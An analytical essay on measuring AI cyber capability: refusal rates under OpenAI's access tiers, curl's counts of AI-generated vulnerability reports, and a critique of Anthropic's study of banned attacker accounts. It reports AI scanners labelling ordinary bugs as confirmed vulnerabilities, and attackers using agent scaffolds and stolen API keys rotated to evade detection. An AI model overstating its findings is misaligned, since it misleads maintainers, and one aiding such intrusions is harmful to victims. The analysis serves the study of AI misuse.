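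Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, which can block ordinary defensive work, but the model itself still refuses most of these advanced requests. The Next Web concluded that the main change was compliance rather than intelligence, which is a fair reading of this test because it measures how often a model responds. But GPT-5.6-Cyber also beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits. It did worse at finding flaws and writing reports on them, and OpenAI attributes this worse result to shorter, less detailed reports.

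A later comparison shows how much refusals can distort a success rate. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in one exploit test, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused them all. In a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and Astra 32%. Astra's score of zero in the exploit test therefore doesn't show whether it could have completed the tasks.

The company can separate refusals from ability with this equation:

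success per request = share of requests answered × success when answered

Suppose a model answers half of a user's cyber requests and succeeds at 40% of those, for an overall success rate of 20%. After the user is approved, it answers 90%. If it does equally well on the additional requests, the overall rate rises to 36% with no change in the model. If the additional requests are harder and it succeeds at only 20% of them, the overall rate rises to 28%, while the success rate on answered requests falls from 40% to 31%. An analyst who looked only at answered requests would think the user was doing worse.

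Approval can also reduce the number of sessions. In its warning, OpenAI suggests rephrasing a blocked request, so a user without approval may open several sessions to get an answer that an approved user gets in one. But a user who no longer expects refusals may bring much more work, especially if they have free credits.

### Who enrols and who becomes visible

In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) called this a plan, so the figures shouldn't go into a chart as April enrolment. OpenAI said that by 3 September thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. In November, The Vanguard USA still gave the number of participants as "thousands".

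These figures can't show how fast individual enrolment grew, because "thousands" could mean 2,000 people or 9,000. The number of groups probably rose from hundreds in April to 2,000 in September, but a team, an organisation and a workspace may not be the same unit.

Group sizes also vary widely. OpenAI says that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which equals 3,000 of AISI's longest attempts on a simulated network, at 100 million tokens each. One member of that size could account for most of the programme's token count while adding only one organisation to its enrolment.

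The members also differ from typical customers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names large banks and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the early participants. A higher success rate among members could therefore reflect their skill rather than their access.

Gaining access to more permissive models may also make a customer's existing work visible. Some business customers use AI services under *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store their requests and responses. In April OpenAI warned that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. If a security firm gives it up to qualify, the firm's sessions will appear in the stored records for the first time, even if it has been doing the same work for a year.

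OpenAI can track much of the enrolled work separately because each access tier has its own model name in the API. But these names are aliases, so the records also need the exact model version. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the default model behind one alias, and OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the other.

A company can estimate the effect of approval itself by comparing newly approved users with applicants who are still waiting. If success rises from 20% to 34% among the approved users and from 20% to 22% among those waiting, approval accounts for about 12 of the 14 points. The comparison works best if approval dates depend on something unrelated to skill, such as a backlog of applications. As with a change of model, the company should leave out the last weeks before approval and compare tasks of the same difficulty.

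## Checking usage records against confirmed vulnerabilities

A company that measures success from transcripts relies on its own judge, usually one of its own models. People outside the company also check some security work. When a user reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, the maintainers have to find out whether it is real before they can fix it. They gain nothing by overrating the work of the model that found it, and every false report wastes their time.

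The curl project has an unusually detailed public record of verdicts on vulnerability reports. Curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a security team investigates each report and accepts or rejects it. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, publishes counts in blog posts and weekly emails. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each.

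### The curl counts from 2024 to 2026

Stenberg reported receiving about two submissions a week in the first half of 2025, of which about 5% were genuine. He classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning worthless reports clearly generated with AI. Excluding these would raise the genuine share to only about 6%, so they alone don't explain why it was so low. Stenberg suspected that many of the other bad reports also involved AI, but he couldn't be sure.

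In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that curl received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, and that the share confirmed fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5%. His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the volume had about doubled again and the confirmed share was back at 15–16%. In one of his weekly emails, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, he gives the rate as one report every 20 hours.

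These statements allow a rough estimate of confirmed flaws per month. One report every 20 hours is about 37 a month. Halving that gives about 18 a month for 2025, and halving it again gives about 9 for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 9 | 18 | 37 |
| Confirmed share | 15% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Confirmed flaws per month | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.7 |

From 2025 to April 2026, confirmed flaws rose about sixfold because volume doubled and the confirmed share tripled. Measured on a logarithmic scale, volume accounts for 38% of that growth and the confirmed share for 62%.

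This answer depends heavily on the baseline. Confirmed flaws have risen about fourfold since 2024, and nearly all of that growth came from more reports. The tripling in the share of reports confirmed was a recovery from a year in which reports doubled while confirmed flaws fell by about a third.

Later totals support the estimate. In posts from November 2026, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities so far that year. That is nearly eight a month, and as many as curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, produced between 2019 and July 2025. stack.watch (2026), a site that tallies published vulnerabilities, lists 9 for curl's developers in 2025 and 69 so far in 2026. Its 2026 figure is probably lower than Stenberg's because the team confirms flaws weeks before publishing them. Neither total depends on a rounded percentage, and both suggest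 at least a sixfold rise.

### Changes in the reporting rules

Curl changed its rules several times in 2026, and each change could have affected the counts. HackerOne, in the table, is a company whose platform many organisations use to receive reports and pay bounties.

| Date in 2026 | Change at curl | Likely effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The bounty has ended, and reports go to GitHub | Fewer careless reports |
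| 1 March | Reports go back to HackerOne, still without payment | Some reporters return |
| 1 July to 3 August | The team accepts no reports | A gap, then a queue with many duplicates |
| 26 October | Reports of low and medium severity go to a public tracker | HackerOne's count for curl drops sharply |
| By November | The team applies a stricter standard for low-severity flaws | A lower confirmed share |

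In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg gave the flood of bad reports as his reason for ending the payments. Ending them probably helped the confirmed share, but it can't explain why people found more flaws, because it removed a reason to look for them. If money had attracted most of the bad reports, the share could have recovered without better tools. But at 2025's rate of 0.9 confirmed flaws a month, reports would have had to fall to about 6 a month for the share to reach 15.5%, and they rose to 37.

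Submissions fell at first, and in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that he couldn't tell whether the move to GitHub was responsible, so February is a poor baseline. Comparing 2025 with April 2026 is fairer because curl used HackerOne in both periods, although it paid for reports only in the first.

AI tools were also finding real vulnerabilities before the bounty ended. All three vulnerabilities awaiting publication in mid-December 2025 came from AI-powered tools, according to *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. Two of that week's six HackerOne reports were clearly slop. A week later, *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* recorded twelve HackerOne submissions with none confirmed, but some good reports arrived by email. The confirmed share on HackerOne that week therefore missed real flaws that the team was receiving.

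The summer pause distorted the counts for each release. *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* listed 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next version, and Stenberg's running totals imply that curl published 18 with it. The September version fixed 9. The October version had a shorter release cycle but fixed 22, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The team had accepted no reports for nearly half of the September cycle, and Stenberg expected people to hold their reports until August, so the fall and rise in these counts are not good evidence that the tools got worse and then much better.

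The October change creates a larger break. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts that the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions as less than high severity. HackerOne's count for curl should therefore fall by at least 90%, regardless of how the total number of reports changes. To continue the series, an analyst has to add the reports from the public tracker and remove duplicates.

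### When a model and a maintainer disagree

Curl's record also lets a model's claims be compared with the maintainers' verdicts. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source code, sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

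In May somebody had scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed that one of them was real. If Anthropic had counted every claim from both scans as a success, it would have reported 50 vulnerabilities instead of 6.

If any real problem counts, the scanner did much better and was right 41 times out of 45, or 91%. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. A company that classifies sessions needs separate labels for bugs and vulnerabilities, because the same work could score 91% or 11% depending on which are counted.

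The 11% is also not clearly worse than the 15–16% for ordinary reports in the spring. With only 45 findings, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 24%, and the team had become stricter in the meantime, increasingly rejecting flaws that depend on combinations of options that nobody uses. The maintainers' standard can change over time, just as a classifier's can, so the company would need the maintainers or other experts to rate a few old reports again under the new rules.

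People who report vulnerabilities can also dispute a verdict. One asked MITRE, which settles disputes over the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to overrule curl's rejection of a flaw that required an illegal host name. MITRE agreed with curl in June. Because the arguments are public, other experts can check this decision, which they can't do with a company's private label.

A count of confirmed flaws also doesn't measure how serious they are. In September an Anthropic employee used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team rated it high severity, only the third such rating since 2021. It counts the same in the total of 81 as each of the five low-severity flaws from November.

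### Duplicates and the supply of old flaws

Ten people may independently find the same real flaw. If the maintainers confirm one report and close the other nine as duplicates, the confirmed share is 10%, even though all ten users succeeded. The nine duplicates add nothing to curl's security, but they still count as successes in a measure of what users can do with AI.

Duplicate reports have become common. Stenberg sees very detailed ones that people could hardly have written without AI. But not all duplicates are independent. When curl announces a fix, many researchers have their models look for similar mistakes in nearby code, so several can find the same flaw from the same public clue. A company that wants to count duplicates as successes should check whether the session began before the clue appeared.

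Independent duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one group finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first group found two thirds of the second group's flaws, so it probably found about two thirds of all the flaws there are:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two groups together found 25, which leaves about 5 undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total if both groups use similar models that find the same mistakes. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says that adding models doesn't necessarily add variety, especially when they have similar training data and examine the same targets.

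The number of flaws found also depends on how many are left to find. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that current tools could find, and researchers find 30% of the remaining ones every six months. They would find 30, then 21, then 15, even though their ability stayed the same. To find 30 again in the second period, they would have to find 43% of the remaining 70, so a flat count can mean that their ability improved.

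This complicates Stenberg's verdict on Mythos. He found no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous 8 to 10 months, though he noted that those tools had easier bugs to find. But the three versions from June to October fixed about 49 vulnerabilities, so either Mythos missed many existing ones or developers had added many new ones. The first seems more likely in such an old program. Still, one scan with an unknown budget is weak evidence about the model.

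Curl's developers merge about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg expects some of them to introduce new flaws. An analyst could separate these from older flaws by using curl's advisories, which record when each flaw entered the code. A rise in newly discovered flaws that date from before 2020, for example, would be hard to attribute to new code.

### Other projects and HackerOne

Many other projects have seen the same rise at the same time, which would be unexpected if curl's rule changes had caused it. When Stenberg informally polled other open-source developers, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend. People with the same problem were probably more likely to answer, so the poll doesn't show how common it is.

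Willison (2026) quotes counts from Willy Tarreau, lead developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. Tarreau's team received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week, with the increase coming from AI slop. By April 2026 it was receiving 5 to 10 a day, most of them correct, and had brought in more maintainers to handle them. It was also receiving duplicate reports daily, which Tarreau says had never happened before. As with curl, the bad reports came first and the good ones later. Tarreau doesn't give an exact share of correct reports, so his counts can't be divided into correct and incorrect reports as curl's can.

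HackerOne's platform-wide figures differ. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, with the valid share steady at roughly 25%. Valid reports therefore rose from about 6,700 to about 11,700 entirely because submissions increased.

The share can stay steady even if experienced researchers become more capable, because less successful newcomers can cancel out the improvement, as they can in a company's usage records. Rice also reports that critical and high-severity flaws rose to 32% of valid findings, from a usual 26–28%. Because volume also rose, the number of serious flaws roughly doubled. HackerOne sells help with sorting and fixing reports, so it has an interest in emphasising the increase, but its figures match what maintainers say.

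Individual bounty programmes can differ from the average. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Agents vs. agents* (2026), the software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 600 to 850 in a typical full year. That is three to five times the earlier pace. Elastic's reports became less reliable on average, unlike curl's. This may be partly because Elastic still pays for reports and curl doesn't, but two projects are too few to test this.

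HackerOne's payouts, a third measure of the same growth, rose 26% in the first half of the year, Sprague says in Help Net Security. If valid reports grew by 76% throughout that period, the average payout per valid report fell by about 28%. Duplicates usually earn nothing, and Sprague expects routine flaws to earn less as AI makes them easier to find. An analyst who measured success by payouts would therefore underestimate the growth in real findings.

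New controls make HackerOne's later figures harder to compare with its earlier ones. Lee (2026) says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that report volume in the third quarter was 130% higher than a year earlier and that the proportion of useful reports was improving. Over the same months, HackerOne began to require proof of identity for bounty programmes and expanded its use of agents to close duplicates and clearly bad reports. The identity check alone could improve the average report by keeping out people who open throwaway accounts.

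Lee's timeline also labels January 2026 the "human-only submission era", which can't be literally true given curl's December reports. HackerOne's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* had already counted more than 1,100 submissions from automated agents, nearly half of them valid. January may have come before the surge, but it can't be treated as a baseline without AI.

Some projects have made it harder for newcomers to report vulnerabilities. Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a browser, set a minimum HackerOne reputation score after receiving more low-quality reports than its team could handle. Since 19 February, researchers without a score have had to contact the team another way, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The share of its HackerOne reports that are valid should rise as a result, but those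 reports no longer include real flaws that beginners find with AI.

### Linking reports to sessions

Public reports can't show how many people use AI for security work. Many of curl's reporters are new to the project and use pseudonyms, so an outsider can't tell whether a rise in reports comes from more people or from more reports per person. People who search and find nothing don't appear in the reports, so the share of reports that are confirmed is a success rate for reports rather than for attempts. That share rises if an agent checks its findings more carefully before the user submits them, even if the agent finds no more flaws.

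Reporters also rarely name the model they used, according to Stenberg. By autumn, every report he had seen for months involved AI to some extent, so there were no unaided reporters left for comparison. The total also includes work by AI companies themselves. Anthropic's 45 findings equal more than five weeks of reports at April's rate, but they don't show what Anthropic's customers achieved.

An AI company could fill some of these gaps by matching its own records with a project's public ones. For curl, it would select sessions involving the project, extract the file, function and type of error for each claimed flaw, and look for a matching report soon afterwards. Curl's public tracker makes this easier for low- and medium-severity reports. The company should wait several months before calculating a result, because maintainers may not have judged recent reports yet.

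Suppose the invented company's judge labels 100 sessions in one month as having found a vulnerability in curl. Users report 60 of the findings to the maintainers, who confirm 9, identify 12 as duplicates of confirmed flaws and reject 39. At least 21 of the 100 sessions therefore found a real vulnerability. The number could be as high as 61, because the 40 unreported findings might all be real.

The company shouldn't assume that the unreported findings are as good as the reported ones. Some users may have stopped because they recognised a mistake, while others may have kept a flaw secret because it was valuable. Stenberg warned that criminals can use the same tools to find the same problems before projects have time to fix them. curl's team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, but attackers could still search its code. Any flaw they found and kept secret would be missing from every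 count in this section.

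## Judging a published claim: Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Some attackers missing from public vulnerability records appear in the records of AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts and ban them. On 3 June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the share of these accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second.

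Anthropic writes that its findings suggest AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's short summary of the study, first concludes that malicious actors are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous. Further down, it calls the evidence only "consistent with" AI helping to raise the threat. Both versions of the claim concern what attackers can do with AI, not just how many use it.

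### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. The study includes only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to identify the attackers' methods, so it leaves out others banned for cyber misuse in the same period.

Anthropic summarized each account's activity and matched the actions in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The catalogue groups methods by *tactic*, the attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data. A *technique* is one way of achieving that goal. Anthropic recorded 13,873 matches across the 832 accounts, an average of 16.7 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, which is close to that average, so Anthropic seems to have counted each technique about once per account, however often the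 attacker used it.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | The attacker's intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection, plus signals from threat intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model can contribute to the requested harm, and how easily the product lets a user automate it |
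| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences |

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the risk zero. Suppose an attacker uses Claude to write working malware but Anthropic finds no victim. If the account gets 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, its points add up to 50 but multiply to zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want to catch such accounts early. They accept that the score therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

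The score can also rise when the attacker's behavior stays the same. Suppose someone makes the same requests in both halves of the year, and the other two parts of their score add up to 35. If a newer model raises the vulnerability part from 10 points to 20, the total rises from 45 to 55. The vulnerability part is closer to evaluated capability than to realized capability, because it reflects what the model could contribute rather than what the attacker got done.

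A move from chat to coding agents probably matters less. The API and Claude Code earn the most points for the product used, but Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk among people who used only chat, only the API or only coding agents. Also, 80% of the accounts were already misusing Claude Code.

### What rose and what stayed the same

The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If each half of the period contributed 416 accounts, the 95% confidence interval for the rise of 22.6 percentage points runs from about 16 to 29.

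The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered, called account discovery, rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for building malware and other attack tools fell by 12%, and for phishing by 8.6%. This is a shift towards work inside networks, but Guru and colleagues call it subtle. They also report that attackers used AI mostly for the early stages of an attack throughout the period. Four tactics from the later stages made up only 8.7% of all matches.

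According to the study, the growth is concentrated in accounts doing the riskiest work, such as *lateral movement* (going from one machine to another inside a network). Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI for that. Even if all 54 were in the second half and rated medium risk or higher, about half of the other 362 accounts in that half would still have had that rating, compared with a third of accounts in the first half. Other risky techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, may explain some of the difference, but the scores of many ordinary accounts probably rose too.

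A small general rise in scores would be enough to increase the share of accounts at or above the medium-risk boundary from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the two halves were about equal in size, roughly 45% of all the accounts scored at or above that boundary. It would then lie near the middle of the distribution, where a small shift moves many accounts across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of 6 points would produce the whole increase. A newer model, an updated safety classifier or better information about victims could each add a few points.

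Guru and colleagues tested one component by removing technical skill from the score, and the accounts stayed in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.96). The points for the model's contribution and for impact need a similar test. Anthropic could publish the average of each part for both halves, then rescore the older accounts with the current classifiers and the same value for the model. If most of the rise remained, newer models and classifiers would no longer explain it well.

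### How strong selection would have to be

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The published percentages show how much detection would have had to change to explain all of it. Call accounts rated medium or above "higher-risk", and let an account's *entry rate* be its chance of ending up in the sample. Then:

odds in the sample = true odds × (entry rate of higher-risk accounts ÷ entry rate of low-risk accounts)

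A share of 33.5% corresponds to odds of 0.335 ÷ 0.665, or 0.504. A share of 56.1% corresponds to odds of 1.278, which is 2.5 times as high. If the true share never changed, higher-risk accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. These invented numbers show what that would look like:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| All higher-risk accounts | 3,350 | 3,350 |
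| All low-risk accounts | 6,650 | 6,650 |
| Higher-risk accounts in the sample | 134 (4.0%) | 224 (6.7%) |
| Low-risk accounts in the sample | 266 (4.0%) | 176 (2.6%) |
| Higher-risk share of the sample | 33.5% | 56% |

A change this large is possible because it can build up over several stages. If detection, the decision to ban and the requirement for detail each came to favour higher-risk accounts by 36% more than before, the combined change would be a factor of 2.5. A threat intelligence team that learned to recognise live intrusions could easily find more of them and document them better. It might also spend less time on people writing crude malware.

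If Anthropic had learned more about every account, it would probably have identified more techniques in each, so the unchanged median of 16 techniques is some evidence against that version of the explanation. But the median is weak evidence about whether investigators concentrated on more dangerous accounts, because the number of techniques correlates only weakly with the score (0.27).

Selection and a real change could also both have contributed to the published figure. If the true share of higher-risk accounts rose to 45%, selection would have had to shift by a factor of only about 1.6 to account for the rest. A mixture seems more likely than either explanation alone, although we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

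Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how many accounts it banned for cyber misuse in each half and how many of those it included in the study. If it included the same proportion both times, the requirement for detail probably changed little. It could also score a random sample of all the bans, including those with little detail on record, though neither step would account for attackers it never detected.

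### The number of attackers, their activity and their success

The study's first key finding is that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. That may well be true, but a rising share of higher-risk accounts doesn't show it. If the number of malicious accounts had halved from 10,000 to 5,000 while the higher-risk share rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, the number of higher-risk accounts would have fallen from 3,350 to 2,805. To measure growth in the number of actors, Anthropic would need an estimate of all malicious accounts, including those it missed.

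The study also has little information about the intensive margin, or how much each attacker did. Using account discovery once adds as much to an attacker's technique count as using it on 50 networks. The median could therefore have stayed at 16 even if attackers did ten times as much work.

The study also doesn't measure how many attempts at each technique worked, and an account can receive impact points for potential consequences. The shift in techniques could therefore mean that attackers got better at moving through networks, or only that more of them tried.

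The study also compares different accounts in the two halves, because a ban ends an account's record. Existing attackers may have moved to riskier work, or new, more dangerous attackers may have arrived. Guru and colleagues write that people are drifting towards the riskiest activities without becoming more skilled. To test that, Anthropic would have to follow the same people across their old and new accounts.

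### Why a count of techniques misses the scaffold

The clearest evidence that a user can achieve more without using more techniques is GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. Yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study, and several low-risk accounts used more.

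The difference was GTG-1002's scaffold, which connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so the agent could work through long stretches of an attack without waiting for a person. People chose the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

Two attackers could each use the same 30 techniques. One might ask the model for advice on each step, try it by hand and return with the result. The other might have a scaffold run the steps in sequence against 20 targets at once. Both would have a technique count of 30, although the second might finish in hours what takes the first several weeks. ATT&CK doesn't yet have an entry for this kind of coordination, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

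The number of techniques an attacker uses is a weak sign of skill. According to Anthropic, the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

A company that wants to detect the effect of a scaffold should record how many actions the agent takes between human instructions, how many targets it works on at once, and how long it takes to get from first access to a stated result. The first two mainly measure autonomy. The third is closest to realized capability, if the company compares targets of similar difficulty.

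Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of the most serious compromises it describes, a person directed every step. In the June study, Anthropic expects scaffolds to become the main difference between high-risk and low-risk attackers, but these cases are a reason not to treat the degree of automation as a measure of severity.

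### Cheaper attacks or more capable attackers

The September report can't show a trend, because Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse. But the cases give much more detail about what attackers achieved than the June scores do. Anthropic uses the term *uplift* for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they could have without it, and judges this by speed, scale and depth.

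Most of the evidence points to cheaper attacks. Attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and phishing, but had agents find targets, build tools and sort stolen data. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Anthropic concludes that automation lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises the cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

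Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which includes 11 months of the data behind the June study, supports this view. For the median piece of AI-assisted malware work, 55 known malware examples already performed the same function. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example.

Lower costs can make new victims worth attacking even if each attack is no more likely to work. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 10% chance of earning $20,000, for an expected return of $2,000. An attacker who has to spend $5,000 on labour won't bother, but one who spends $500 will. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, draws this conclusion from the report. But the same company would also become worth attacking at the old cost of $5,000 if a better model raised the chance of success to 30%, and the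 expected return to $6,000. A rise in attacks on small companies therefore can't show whether attacks became cheaper or more likely to work.

Other cases look more like a gain in capability. A group in China ran agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in network and security products, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible findings in a month. The group tested one security product in its own lab and confirmed several previously unknown flaws. Two members were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security, so the case is poor evidence of what beginners can do with AI.

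The report's account of a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone includes one of its few figures that resemble a success rate. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had gained internal access to at least 14, or a third. Without a comparable earlier campaign, we can't know whether that rate is an improvement. Anthropic also chose the case because it was notable, and a lone attacker who failed against all 42 targets would be less likely to appear in the report.

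Whether agents made these attacks cheaper or the attackers more capable depends partly on who the attacker is. A state intelligence service could already pay a team to run such a campaign, so agents mainly save it money and time. The hacktivist probably couldn't have hired that team, so the lower cost raises their realized capability, just as a price cut does for users who previously couldn't afford to retry a task.

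The same case shows why an account is an unreliable proxy for an attacker. The hacktivist's month-long campaign ran entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A tool switched between the keys so that the attacker's requests blended in with the customers' traffic. In usage records, one new attacker would look like several established customers who had started doing security work. The customers also paid for the attacker's usage, so a price change would have had little effect on how much the attacker used.

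Good evidence still supports Anthropic's view that attackers are achieving more with AI. The rise in risk scores is too large to be chance, and the techniques shifted as Anthropic's explanation predicts. In the September cases, one intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and individuals ran campaigns against many victims that Anthropic believes would have needed a team a year earlier. Public attack frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffold that GTG-1002 used, so less skilled people could plausibly get similar results. Projects such as curl have also confirmed far more AI-assisted vulnerability reports than in 2025, so users' results have improved in at least one kind of security work.

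Together, this evidence makes it more likely than not that some attackers can do more than before. It doesn't establish that their capability rose 1.7-fold, as the risk ratings might suggest, or that typical attackers can do more too. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so the September cases involve weaker models, and attackers may have gained as much from better scaffolds as from new models. To measure the change, Anthropic would have to count both failed and successful intrusions in each period, including those by attackers whose records were too thin for the June study.
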